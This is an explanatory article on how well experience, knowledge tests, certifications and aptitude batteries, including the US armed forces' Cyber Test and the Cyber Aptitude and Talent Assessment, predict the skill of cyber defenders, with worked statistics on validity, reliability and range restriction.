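# What predicts the skill of cyber defenders: experience, knowledge, certifications and aptitude tests

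## What is being predicted, and how a predictor is tested

A cyber defender monitors a computer network, judges the alerts from its security software and responds to intrusions. Two defenders with the same job title can differ widely in how many intruders they catch. An employer choosing between them would like to predict which one will notice the next intrusion, and can look at years of experience, tests of security knowledge, professional certifications, the cognitive tests that armed forces use to pick recruits, or a work sample, in which the candidate does a piece of the actual job. Researchers who test AI attack agents against human defenders need the same information, because an agent that evades a weak group of defenders may fail against a strong one.

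Psychologists who study hiring call a measure used to forecast later performance a predictor, and they call that performance the criterion. A predictor can forecast one criterion well and another badly, so it helps to first define a defender's performance.

### The work and how to score it

The work starts with triage, in which the defender goes through a queue of alerts and decides which ones deserve a closer look. Many alerts come from harmless activity that resembles an attack. During investigation, the defender gathers logs and other traces to establish what happened and which machines the intruder reached. In the response, the defender cuts off a machine, closes an account or blocks an address, and afterwards repairs the damage.

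Triage is the easiest part to quantify. Sensitivity is the share of real attacks that a defender flags. Precision is the share of the defender's flags that are real attacks. Suppose a queue holds 100 alerts, of which 4 are real attacks. Two defenders work through the queue, and two other people process it without looking at the alerts.

| | Alerts flagged | Real attacks among them | Sensitivity | Precision | Alerts judged correctly |
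|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender A | 10 | 3 | 75% | 30% | 92% |
| Defender B | 2 | 2 | 50% | 100% | 98% |
| Flags everything | 100 | 4 | 100% | 4% | 4% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 96% |

The last column shows why plain accuracy is a poor score for this job. A defender who flags nothing gets 96 of 100 alerts right, which is more than defender A. Sensitivity and precision need to be reported together, because a defender can raise sensitivity just by flagging more alerts, or precision just by flagging fewer. Defenders A and B may be equally good at telling an attack from harmless traffic and differ only in how much suspicion they need before they act. A predictor that correlates with sensitivity alone could therefore be identifying people who flag alerts more readily, not people who are better at recognizing attacks.

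Time to detect is the interval between the intruder's first action and the defender's flag. Averaging it over detected attacks alone makes defenders look faster when they miss the hard ones. Suppose defender B finds two attacks after 5 minutes each, while defender A finds the same two after 5 minutes each and a third after 50. A's average is 20 minutes and B's is 5, although A matched B on the first two attacks and also caught the third.

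Chance also strongly affects a defender's score when a queue contains few attacks, so a single queue is a weak measure of one person's skill. If each queue contains four attacks that are equally hard and independent of one another, a defender who catches three quarters of such attacks in the long run will catch all four in about 32% of queues and two or fewer in about 26%.

### Four criteria

Studies of defenders measure skill in four ways: trainees' grades in security courses, supervisors' ratings of work over months, exercise results, and performance on controlled detection tasks. Exercises simulate attacks on a practice network, and people often work in teams, which makes it hard to separate one member's contribution from the rest. In a controlled detection task, each participant judges alerts or traffic in which the experimenter has planted the attacks. Researchers can calculate sensitivity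 only if someone knows the full list of attacks. Live operations seldom allow this because nobody can count the intrusions that everyone missed.

Research on other occupations shows that how strongly a predictor correlates with performance depends greatly on the criterion used. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, analysed 630 samples from 467 technical reports on one United States Employment Service test battery. For jobs of medium complexity, general cognitive ability correlated 0.64 with grades, 0.55 with work samples, 0.53 with instructors' ratings, 0.44 with supervisors' ratings and 0.37 with production records. These correlations are corrected for measurement error in each criterion, so noise in supervisors' ratings does not explain the gap. Production records were more consistent than supervisors' ratings,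 yet ability predicted them least well of the five criteria.

This is partly because the criteria demand different things. A written examination closely resembles a cognitive test. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes maximum from typical performance. A soldier who repairs a broken radio while an observer ticks off the steps will usually make a full effort for that short time. Over a year of ordinary work, effort varies from person to person, and ability accounts for less of the result. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) cites older data with the same pattern, in which ability correlated 0.49 with hands-on performance tests and 0.27 with supervisors' ratings.

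Exercises and controlled tasks measure defenders' maximum performance, not how they typically perform, such as late in a quiet night shift. A test that correlates at 0.6 with grades may be good for selecting people for a course but still not show who will notice an intruder on that shift. Supervisors' ratings do cover ordinary work, but a supervisor may reward helpfulness or clear reports, and may never learn of a missed attack. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues concede that ratings may leave out important parts of performance, but point out that most of what the field knows about predictors rests on them.

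### Validity, incremental validity and reliability

The validity of a predictor is its correlation, r, with a criterion. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation, and its square is the share of the variation in performance that the predictor explains. A predictor with a validity of 0.30 therefore explains 9% of the variation. It can still help an employer who chooses among many applicants, because it raises the average performance of those hired even though many individual forecasts are wrong.

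A small study gives only an imprecise estimate of a correlation. With 50 people and an observed r of 0.30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.53. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) reports that validity studies usually had 40 to 70 employees, and that for decades psychologists mistook the resulting variation between studies for real differences between workplaces.

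An employer who already uses one test wants to know what a second one would add. That gain is the incremental validity, and it depends on the overlap between the two as well as on the strength of the newcomer. If the predictors have validities r₁ and r₂ and correlate r₁₂ with each other, the validity R of their best weighted combination follows from

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Schmidt and Hunter's figures show how overlap between two predictors limits what the second one adds. Cognitive ability alone had a validity of 0.51. Questionnaires about a person's life history had a validity of 0.35 but correlated 0.50 with ability, and adding them to ability raised the combined validity only to 0.52. Adding integrity tests instead, which had a validity of 0.41 and no correlation with ability, raised it to 0.65. Likewise, a new cyber test that correlates well with performance may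 add almost nothing to an intelligence test if it mostly measures the same thing.

Reliability is the consistency with which a measure gives the same person the same score. Researchers can estimate it by repeating a test after some months, comparing two raters, or checking whether the items of a test give consistent results. These methods detect different kinds of error. For ratings, Sackett and colleagues recommend measuring agreement between raters, because the largest source of error is the personal view of a single supervisor. They cite average reliabilities of 0.61 for ratings in non-managerial jobs and 0.46 in managerial jobs. Salgado and Moscoso found a reliability of 0.70 for ratings that supervisors made only for research.

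Error in either measure pulls the observed correlation towards zero:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of predictor × reliability of criterion)

With a true correlation of 0.50, a test reliability of 0.80 and a rating reliability of 0.60, the expected observed correlation is 0.50 × √0.48, or about 0.35. To estimate the correlation with a perfectly measured criterion, analysts divide the observed correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability. They normally don't correct for error in the predictor, because an employer has to decide with the imperfect test. A lower assumed reliability for the criterion gives a higher estimate of validity.

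Averaging more measurements makes a score more reliable. If a single measurement has reliability r, the average of k comparable ones has reliability k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r). Salgado and Moscoso use this rule to show that reliability rises from 0.70 with one supervisor to 0.82 with two and 0.87 with three. In a detection task, adding attacks has the same effect as adding supervisors. If a task with 4 attacks had a reliability of 0.40, one with 16 comparable attacks would have about 0.73. A study that plants only a few attacks may therefore miss a good predictor.

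### When only the high scorers remain

Validity studies often cover only people who have already passed some selection, and this weakens correlations further. Imagine an academy that admits only the best tenth on an entrance test. The students' scores lie close together, so differences in score can account for little of the difference in their results, even if the test would separate good from poor students very well among all applicants. This is range restriction. The standard correction for its simplest form needs the standard deviation S of the predictor among all applicants and the standard deviation s among those studied:

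R = (S/s)·r / √(1 + (S²/s² − 1)·r²)

Here r is the correlation in the selected group and R is the estimate for all applicants. If the observed r is 0.30 and applicants' scores spread 1.5 times as widely as those of the people hired, the numerator is 0.45, the denominator is √(1 + 1.25 × 0.09) = 1.055, and R is about 0.43. The correction doubles the explained share of the variation from 9% to 18% without any new data. In *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers*, Lif, Sommestad and colleagues (2022) used the formula with a ratio of 2.25 for Sweden's general enlistment test, which raised the test's correlation with cyber course scores from 0.22 to 0.45.

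The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line with equal scatter along it, and that people were selected on the predictor alone. Sackett and colleagues consider the second condition exceedingly rare in hiring. Employers also weigh interviews, references and unrecorded impressions. Selection on something else narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that it correlates with those scores, and Sackett and colleagues calculate that the effect becomes sizeable only at correlations of about 0.70 or more. When the spread among applicants is unknown, they advise leaving the predictor's correlation uncorrected and saying that it is probably an underestimate. That advice fits studies of working defenders, whose employers hired them on a mixture of degrees, certificates and interviews.

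### A yardstick from other occupations

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 article summarised 85 years of research on 19 selection methods and was the standard reference on what predicts job performance for more than two decades. Sackett and colleagues recalculated its estimates in 2022 and discussed them again in 2023. Both sets of estimates use supervisors' ratings as the main measure of job performance.

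| Predictor | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Revised value exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

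Much of the drop comes from a change in how analysts correct for range restriction. Earlier analysts took correction factors from studies in which employers had hired applicants partly on their test scores, and applied them to whole collections of studies. About 80% of the studies in those collections had tested people already in their jobs, who had usually been hired on some other basis. Sackett and colleagues argue that such people's scores are only slightly restricted, so the large correction inflated the results. After the revision, measures tied to a particular job are stronger predictors than general traits. That favours knowledge tests and work samples for experienced defenders, but neither suits recruits who have yet to learn the work. Sackett and colleagues still regard cognitive ability as the best available predictor of success in long and costly training.

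Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reject Sackett and colleagues' revision for cognitive ability. They argue that as people fail probation, win promotion or leave, the range of scores narrows among those who stay, even if the employer never used the test. They also object that Sackett and colleagues reasoned about how much the range could have narrowed instead of using available data. The manual for the Employment Service's battery lists the standard deviation of every sample. In the 1980s, the psychologist John Hunter used those figures to estimate that scores in the working population spread about 1.5 times as widely as those of the employees studied.

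That is the ratio in the worked example above, where it raised 0.30 to 0.43. In their reply, Sackett and colleagues cite a newer set of studies with the same battery, covering about 38,000 people, in which applicants' scores were spread only 6% more widely than employees'. For the older set, they adjusted Salgado and Moscoso's re-analysis because applicants for one job vary less than the whole workforce, and the ratio fell to about 1.16. With that ratio, the direct formula raises 0.30 to only 0.34.

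Newer evidence weakens the case for 0.51 whichever ratio is right. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), a meta-analysis that Sackett co-wrote, pooled 153 samples from this century with 40,740 people. The average correlation between ability and job performance was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. Ones and Viswesvaran had objected to an earlier version because it left the studies of current employees uncorrected for range restriction. But even applying Hunter's ratio of 1.5 to the whole 0.22 gives only about 0.32 with the formula for direct selection. The critics prefer a correction for indirect selection, which gave a result about a fifth higher in an earlier re-analysis of Hunter's results. An increase of that size would still leave the estimate below 0.51. Several of the critics maintained their position in *In defence of cognitive ability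 testing* (2025), written with Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues.

Averages over all occupations may understate the value of ability for defenders. Schmidt and Hunter reported 0.56 for complex technical jobs and 0.23 for unskilled ones. The absolute numbers are in dispute, but Salgado and Moscoso also found higher values in more complex work.

Researchers argue far less about years of experience. In *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) found that the experience people bring to a new employer correlated 0.06 with job performance, across 44 samples and 11,785 people, and 0.11 with performance in training. Counting only experience with relevant tasks, jobs or occupations raised the correlation with job performance only to 0.07. The correlation was somewhat stronger when people had just started the new job.

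Schmidt and Hunter cite correlations between experience and performance of 0.33 for supervisors' ratings and 0.47 for work samples among workers with no more than five years on the job. Performance rose steadily over those years and then levelled off, because by then most people in these mid-level jobs had learned what they could from the work. Years of experience can therefore distinguish a novice from someone in their fourth year, but are almost no help in distinguishing someone in their eighth year from someone in their eighteenth. Experiments that compare novices with professionals on security alerts will tend to find a larger effect of experience than a recruiter will see among applicants who all have ten years of experience.

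## The Cyber Test of the United States armed forces

The United States armed forces train many recruits who have never worked in computing for cyber jobs, so they need a way to choose them that doesn't depend on experience. All services start with the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), nine multiple-choice tests on words, mathematics, spatial puzzles and technical subjects such as electronics and car repair. Two verbal and two mathematical tests from the ASVAB make up the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which the services use to decide who may enlist. Psychologists treat the AFQT as a measure of general cognitive ability. Each service then adds up ASVAB scores in its own way to decide who qualifies for which job.

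In 2005 the Department of Defense ordered a review of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, partly because its content seemed dated. The review panel made 22 recommendations in March 2006, including a new test of information and communications technology literacy. The Air Force led the work on this test. According to *Development of a Cyber/Information Technology Knowledge Test for Military Enlisted Technical Training Qualification* (Trippe, Moriarty and colleagues, 2014), the developers began with 79 statements of what people in computing jobs know, mostly from civilian sources. They then asked 72 military specialists which of these a recruit might know before any training, and ended up with 39. The services first called the test the Information/Communications Technology Literacy test and later renamed it the Cyber Test.

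### What the items cover, and why

The test has 29 multiple-choice items and takes 15 to 20 minutes. *Cyber Selection Test Research Effort for U.S. Army New Accessions* (Canali, Wind and Willford, 2017) reports that 36% of the items concern software and the set-up of personal computers, 27% networks, 23% security and 14% programming and web development. Typical questions are which kind of program suits a given task, what an IP address or a virus is, and how data formats differ. Most of this is general computer literacy. Specialists considered 74% of the statements about computer operations suitable for beginners, but only 30% of those about security.

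Such easy questions can still be useful because they are not meant to certify anyone's skill. During the Second World War, the Army Air Forces found that "information tests", which check what a person knows about a field, were among their best tools for assigning recruits to jobs. Trippe, Jose and colleagues (2016) explain in *Validation of the Information/Communications Technology Literacy Test* that people pick up knowledge about things they like and spend time on. A recruit who already knows what a network protocol is has a head start on the course, and has probably also tinkered with computers by choice. Knowledge is also harder to fake than interest, which applicants who want the job can exaggerate if asked about it directly.

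The pilot study of 684 recruits and trainees gave this idea some support. The developers asked participants about their past use of computers, and those who reported building or repairing them tended to score higher on the knowledge items. The same answers were only weakly related to most ASVAB scores, apart from the electronics test. The developers later dropped these questions because applicants might distort their answers and because the answers predicted grades poorly.

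### Eight training courses

The main validation covered six Air Force courses and two Navy courses. Students took the test at the start, and the researchers compared their scores with their final grades. These are the correlations for the 1,127 students with complete data, before any correction.

| Course | Students | AFQT | Cyber Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intelligence analysis | 79 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
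| Satellite wideband telemetry | 138 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Ground radio communication | 170 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Communications, network, switch and crypto systems | 161 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Communications-computer systems operations | 188 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Communications-computer systems controller | 147 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Navy information systems technician | 183 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Navy cryptologic technician, networks | 61 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
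| Weighted average | 1,127 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The general test predicted better in six courses and the Cyber Test in two, but each course had so few students that the difference in any one of them means little. The Cyber Test did clearly better than the ASVAB's electronics test, which averaged 0.22 even though it was used to select people for several of these jobs. Judging by their titles, most of the courses taught people to run communications and computer systems rather than to look for intruders.

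The criterion here is success in training, as in every other study of the Cyber Test described below. Salgado and Moscoso found that general ability predicts grades better than it predicts performance at work, so the AFQT's lead over the Cyber Test might be different if the criterion were performance at work.

Because all these students had already met ASVAB thresholds, Trippe and colleagues corrected for range restriction, using a formula that handles several tests at once. The correction changes the picture considerably:

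| | Uncorrected | Corrected for range restriction |
|---|---|---|
| AFQT alone | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Cyber Test alone | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Gain from adding the Cyber Test to the AFQT | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| Gain from adding the electronics test instead | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Gain from adding a non-verbal reasoning test instead | 0.012 | 0.006 |

The validities of 0.73 and 0.64 are corrected values, and the corresponding gain from adding the Cyber Test is 0.022. The better-known gain of about 0.05 goes with the uncorrected validities of 0.41 and 0.37. Both gains are differences between correlations, not percentages of variation explained. Squaring the average correlations before and after adding the test shows that the variation explained rises by roughly 4 percentage points without the correction and 3 with it, so a gain of "under 1%" is wrong either way.

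The correction raises both validities but lowers the gain because it also raises the correlation between the two tests. Under the formula for combining two predictors, the averages imply that the AFQT and the Cyber Test correlated about 0.44 among the students but would correlate about 0.70 among all applicants. This is consistent with the pilot study, where the corrected correlation between the AFQT and the knowledge items ranged from 0.55 to 0.77. In a group with the full range of ability, people who know a lot about computers also tend to do well on the AFQT, so the Cyber Test adds less information to the AFQT score.

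The correction raises the correlation considerably, from 0.41 to 0.73. If the simple formula for one predictor applied, an increase this large would require applicants' scores to spread about 2.4 times as widely as the students' scores. The correction has a firmer basis here than in most civilian studies, because the services had selected these students on the tests that go into the formula. But the corrected correlation describes a hypothetical course open to every applicant. The uncorrected column is the relevant one for a school that wants to rank the students it actually receives.

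Trippe and colleagues consider even the small gain worth having. The ASVAB's other technical tests add a similar amount to the AFQT, between 0.012 and 0.034 after correction, and a gain of 0.02 can be useful in a programme that screens very large numbers of people. They also note that the calculation assumes the services use the AFQT to rank applicants from the top down. In practice the services only check whether an applicant clears a threshold, which discards part of the AFQT's information and leaves more for the Cyber Test to add.

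### A harder Navy course and two Army jobs

The Navy redesigned its course for network cryptologic technicians near the end of this study, so the researchers tested another 118 trainees. Trainees who scored below 70% on any module went before a review board, and 42 of the 118 did not graduate. For those who dropped out, the researchers averaged their grades on the modules they had taken, which kept the weakest students in the analysis. The Cyber Test correlated 0.46 with grades, the AFQT 0.40, and the two combined 0.52. After correction, the AFQT had the higher correlation, at 0.79 against 0.69 for the Cyber Test. Trippe and colleagues think the correction method may partly explain this reversal, because it adjusts the spread of ASVAB scores directly but adjusts the spread of Cyber Test scores only through their correlation with ASVAB scores.

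The Army study of 2016 was larger and used more criteria. Soldiers took the test in the first week of training for one of two jobs: information systems operator (1,805 soldiers) or nodal network systems operator (314). Near the end of the course they rated each other's work, took a test of general soldiering knowledge and answered questions about how well the job suited them. Trippe, Jose and colleagues report these correlations with the Cyber Test, without correction:

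| Criterion | Information systems | Nodal network systems |
|---|---|---|
| Final course grade | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Ratings by classmates | 0.33 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Graduating without an academic failure | 0.16 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Feeling that the job fits | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Test of general soldiering knowledge | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The grade correlation of 0.41 is based on the 524 soldiers whose grades the researchers could obtain. Canali and colleagues show it next to 1,805, the number who took the test.

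*Cyber Aptitude Assessment* (Waage and Morris, 2015), an early review for Army readers, described the Cyber Test as a better predictor of success in these two jobs than existing ASVAB scores. The Cyber Test did predict better than the electronics test, but hardly better than the AFQT, which correlated 0.39 and 0.45 with grades in the two courses. It is more useful as an addition to the AFQT. In the information systems course, adding it raised the correlation with grades from 0.39 to 0.45, or from 0.51 to 0.55 after correction. However, the Army already picks people for these jobs with combinations of several ASVAB tests, and adding the Cyber Test to those raised the corrected correlation by only 0.02 to 0.03.

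The classmates' ratings come closest to measuring job performance. Up to three fellow students rated how well a soldier set up networks, handled hardware and software, applied network security and found faults. Raters agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.53 for the average rating in the information systems course. Correcting for this unreliability would raise the correlation from 0.33 to about 0.45. The ratings still come from training rather than the job, and they do not cover how well a soldier spots an attack.

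The answers about job fit bear on the claim that the test measures interest. In the information systems course, the AFQT correlated 0.20 with perceived fit, and adding the Cyber Test raised this to 0.30. In the other course, the AFQT had practically no relation to fit (0.02), while the Cyber Test correlated 0.16. General ability alone therefore doesn't explain why soldiers with higher Cyber Test scores felt better suited to the job. In both courses, however, soldiers with higher scores were less inclined to re-enlist.

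However, the Cyber Test also measures a good deal of general ability. Its scores had a correlation of 0.36 with scores on an exam of soldiering knowledge, which has nothing to do with computers. The AFQT predicted the soldiering scores even better, at 0.44.

Recruiters may find the results by score band easier to use than a correlation. The test's scale has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 among American youth.

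| Cyber Test score | Average grade, information systems course | Graduated without an academic failure |
|---|---|---|
| 44 or less | 74% | 70% |
| 45–49 | 79% | 80% |
| 50–54 | 80% | 87% |
| 55–59 | 82% | 91% |
| 60 or more | 86% | 90% |

Most of the reduction in failures comes from screening out low scorers. Above 55, higher scores were associated with better grades but not with fewer failures.

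### Cyber warfare airmen and cyber officers

Two Air Force studies examined courses closer to actual cyber operations, but used older tests instead of the Cyber Test. *What makes Air Force cyber warfare training hard?*, by Saner, Bloomfield and Campbell, examined the course for enlisted cyber warfare operators, which covers a lot of material in a short time. The blocks on Windows and Linux were the hardest, and students were most likely to fail there, but 92% of students completed the course.

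Students with higher scores on the ASVAB's general composite, which combines verbal and mathematical tests, were more likely to finish. Those with more education, or with higher scores on the mechanical composite or a separate reasoning test, needed less remedial training. Students with higher scores on the electrical composite, which covers mathematics, science and electronics, got higher grades in the Windows and Linux blocks. Saner and colleagues conclude that general ability and prior technical knowledge both help, and that selection should measure both. They report neither the number of students nor the size of any effect, so the strength of these relations is unclear. Their evidence on knowledge is also indirect, because the mechanical and electrical composites include questions about car repair, science and mathematics but none about networks or operating systems.

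A completion rate of 92% also makes completion a poor criterion for judging a test. If a test's scores followed a normal curve, their correlation with completion would be only about 0.55 even if every student who failed had scored below every student who passed, because scores would still vary among the 92% who completed. Low correlations with graduation, such as the Army's 0.16, partly reflect this limit.

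*Technical Report on Cross-Validation of AFOQT Form S for Cyberspace Operations* (Manley, 2016) compared officers' grades at the Air Force's cyber school with their scores on the Air Force Officer Qualifying Test (AFOQT), a battery that officer candidates take before they are commissioned. The school taught officers to defend and run networks. It had no entrance test and chose officers by their university degree or coursework. In the first group of 295 officers, the AFOQT's five composite scores correlated between 0.29 and 0.38 with final grades, without correction for range restriction. Twelve of these officers failed to finish, 10 of whom had grades in the bottom two fifths.

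Word knowledge and general science were the best single predictors among the subtests, at 0.34 each, while mathematics knowledge reached only 0.25, which is surprising for a technical school. Manley suggests that range restriction may be part of the reason, because the entry rules favour technical degrees and officers with such degrees differ less in mathematics than in vocabulary. The finding therefore shows only that testing mathematics again adds little once the school has selected for it, not that mathematics matters less to cyber officers.

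Personality scales were weaker predictors. A tendency to become stressed under pressure correlated −0.22 with grades, and a drive to achieve correlated 0.21. Manley then looked for the best combination of predictors and chose word knowledge, general science, instrument comprehension (reading aircraft instruments) and the drive to achieve. To check that the weights did not just fit chance patterns, he enlarged the group to 586 officers, split it at random, set the weights in one half and tested them in the other. The combination correlated 0.43 with grades in one half and 0.40 in the other, only slightly better than the AFOQT's academic composite alone.

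### Benefits and costs of testing knowledge

The Cyber Test is short and cheap to give, and it shows smaller score differences between demographic groups than most of the tests it might replace. Trippe and colleagues compared the scores of about 52,000 applicants and expressed each difference in standard deviations.

| Gap in average score | Cyber Test | AFQT | Electronics test |
|---|---|---|---|
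| White and Black applicants | 0.55 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| White and Hispanic applicants | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Men and women | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

The gaps between groups are clearly smaller on the Cyber Test than on the electronics test, but compared with the AFQT, only the racial and ethnic gaps are smaller. The gap between men and women is wider than on the AFQT, as one might expect if the Cyber Test partly measures a hobby that more boys than girls take up. A test with smaller gaps can still be unfair if the same score means different things for different groups. The Army study checked this in the information systems course and found no significant difference between groups in how steeply grades rose with the score.

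The test's main drawback is that it must be kept up to date. In *Cyber Test Development* (2018), Koch, Trippe and colleagues reviewed the 58 items in use since 2011 and removed 12 as outdated or likely to become so. Some items referred to old software such as Windows XP and Vista, others to habits that had become less common, such as connecting a printer by cable. Most of the removed items still separated strong from weak applicants. The military specialists whom the reviewers surveyed expected questions about bits and bytes, binary numbers and basic network terms to last longer.

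To replace items, the team tried out 242 new ones on about 85,000 applicants and kept only 117. Many of the rejected items were so difficult that applicants did little better than guessing, because experts find it hard to imagine what a beginner doesn't know.

The test is also vulnerable to leaks. It has only two fixed versions of 29 items, so a few applicants who remember the questions can give later applicants a real advantage. Koch and colleagues were preparing an adaptive version, in which a computer picks each question based on the answers so far. It would draw on pools of 87 or 130 items, so two applicants would rarely see the same test. An adaptive test needs good items at every level, but the old items measured high scorers near the selection threshold well and everyone else less precisely.

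A knowledge test can also miss able people who have had little contact with computers, which Canali and colleagues list among its drawbacks. By 2017 the Army had begun work on two tests that need no computing knowledge, one of general skills common to cyber jobs and one of systems thinking. The Air Force planned to fund the Cyber Aptitude and Talent Assessment, a battery of cognitive tasks. Prior knowledge also does not predict well everywhere, and was only a weak predictor among Swedish conscripts.

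### Use in 2025 and 2026

The number of able novices the test excludes depends on how each service uses it. From June 2014, the Army required applicants for two cyber jobs to score at least 60 on the Cyber Test, in addition to at least 112 on an ASVAB composite for skilled technical work. About one in six young Americans would score 60 or higher on the Cyber Test. A bright recruit who had never taken an interest in computers could not get in. The Air Force began using the test in the same month, but only to admit more applicants. Those who missed the normal threshold by up to five percentile points could still qualify with a 60 on the Cyber Test.

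The Navy also treats the test as an alternative route. In January 2026, the Navy's personnel website included it in the entry requirements for three occupations, and only for new recruits (MyNavyHR, 2026). Future cyber warfare technicians can qualify with a total of at least 239 on either of two combinations of ordinary ASVAB scores, or with at least 176 on the Cyber Test, mathematics knowledge and the verbal tests combined, including at least 60 on the Cyber Test. Information systems technicians need 212 on the ordinary route, or 159 from the Cyber Test and two mathematical tests, again with at least 60 on the Cyber Test. The ordinary totals count four scores (one of them counts mathematics twice) and the alternatives count three, so the required average for the first job is about 60 on the ordinary route and 59 on the alternative, and for the second it is 53 on both. The Navy therefore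 lets computer knowledge replace other abilities but barely lowers the overall standard.

The unofficial recruits' guide *Cyber Operations* describes a similar exchange for some current Air Force cyber jobs, which require either a general score of 64 or a general score of 54 with a Cyber Test score of 60. If that is right, the reduction in the required general score has grown from five points to ten since 2014. The cyber warfare specialty, whose training Saner and colleagues studied, has a different requirement. In June 2025 the Louisiana National Guard's job notice *Cyber Warfare Operations* (2025) set a minimum of 70 on the Electronic Data Processing Test. This test consists of analogies, arithmetic problems and patterns, and requires no knowledge of computers.

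## The Cyber Aptitude and Talent Assessment

Psychologists at the University of Maryland built the Cyber Aptitude and Talent Assessment (CATA) to find people who would make good cyber defenders but have never taken an interest in computers. A test of computer knowledge cannot identify these people, so CATA contains no questions about computing. It measures memory, reasoning, attention and a few attitudes. Its developers claim that it can reveal a talent for cyber work in people who have not yet learned any.

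The idea came from language training, where the armed forces use the Defense Language Aptitude Battery to choose people for courses. The university's Center for Advanced Study of Language had created the second version of this test. Many students begin with no knowledge of the language they will study, so the armed forces need to know who will learn easily, whatever languages they already speak. In 2013 the Department of Defense decided to look for better ways to select cyber personnel and, as Waage and Morris report, named the language battery as one possible model.

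The test's developers excluded specific skills because these soon become outdated, and verbal ability because the ASVAB already covers it, according to *Use of Technology-Enhanced Work Simulations for Cyber Assessment*, a review for the Air Force (Coovert, Martin and colleagues, 2019).

The Maryland programme also produced some evidence that knowledge tests miss able people. *Cyber knowledge is here, but not evenly distributed* describes a survey of students and other local people. The best predictors of cyber knowledge were a background in computer science, seeing oneself as a gamer and general academic ability. The top quarter on knowledge was less diverse than the top quarter on ability, so employers who select on knowledge alone will pass over some people with high ability scores. The survey did not measure performance in cyber work, so it cannot show that those people would have become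 good defenders.

### Four kinds of cyber job

Campbell, O'Rourke and Bunting set out the model behind CATA in 2015. They proposed that every cyber job needs critical thinking, which includes working memory and reasoning, and that jobs differ along two axes. The first runs from proactive work, which means anticipating the results of an action, to reactive work, which means recognizing problems and responding to them. The second runs from real-time work, where people have to decide quickly as the situation changes, to deliberate work, where they can wait until they have all the information.

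| | Real-time | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Attacking | Development |
| Reactive | Defending | Forensics |

CATA has one section for the core and one for each end of the two axes. This is the content that Coovert and colleagues list, with the jobs for which each section should matter under the model:

| Section | What it measures | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking | Visuospatial working memory, rule induction, complex problem-solving, spatial visualization | All |
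| Real-time action | Speed of response, pattern recognition and scanning, resistance to interference | Attacking, defending |
| Reactive thinking | Anomaly detection, vigilance | Defending, forensics |
| Proactive thinking | Creativity, building mental models, modelling how a program runs | Attacking, development |
| Deliberate action | Need to reach a solution, enjoyment of hard thinking, tolerance for risk | Development, forensics |

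A defender who watches live alerts has to react in real time, so the model adds five important abilities to the core ones for this work. They are anomaly detection (noticing information that does not fit the expected pattern), vigilance (staying attentive during a long task), perceptual speed (scanning incoming information quickly), responding fast, and resisting interference from earlier information.

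Real defenders do work that falls into more than one cell of the grid. Triage is real-time work, but a defender who then spends two days reconstructing an intrusion is doing something close to forensics, where a strong need to reach a solution could be harmful. In *Assessing Aptitude and Talent for Cyber Operations*, the Maryland team (Saner, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) calls describing cyber work roles concisely one of the biggest challenges in building the battery.

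Many of the tasks come from experimental psychology. Waage and Morris list Recent Probes as the measure of resistance to interference. In tasks of this kind, people memorize a small set of items, then see one more item and decide as fast as they can whether it was in the set. On the hard trials, the item was not in the current set but was in the previous one. It seems familiar, so people take longer to reject it and make more mistakes. A defender has a similar problem when an address from yesterday's incident turns up in today's harmless traffic. The 2015 version used Letter Sets to measure rule induction, which belongs to the core. Test-takers see several groups of letters and have to find the one that breaks the rule the others follow.

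### The public evidence

While building the battery, the Maryland researchers tried to find out why government cyber courses are hard. Bunting's *Cyber Aptitude and the Science of Intellectual Assessment* describes 30 hours of interviews in 2013 and 2014 with 11 current and former students, including good, average and poor ones. The students were interviewed from a list of 214 questions. Their answers pointed to a fast pace, too much material, poor teaching methods, too little practice and huge differences in what students already knew.

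Bunting offers CATA as the solution to the differences between students. But the battery is designed not to measure prior knowledge, so a class selected with it could still contain both experienced programmers and complete beginners. Better selection would also not change the teaching. Bunting also hypothesizes about which abilities suit which jobs, for example that vigilance for rare events matters in real-time missions, but the eleven interviews behind these hypotheses cannot test them.

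The team then adapted the battery for the Air Force. *Cyber Aptitude and Talent Assessment*, a licensing notice from UM Ventures, describes this version as a way to find the people best suited to train as cyber warfare operators. Saner and colleagues, who were part of the CATA team, studied the training course for these operators using only tests the Air Force already had. They found that general ability helps students finish, which is encouraging for any ability test but is not evidence for CATA's new tasks.

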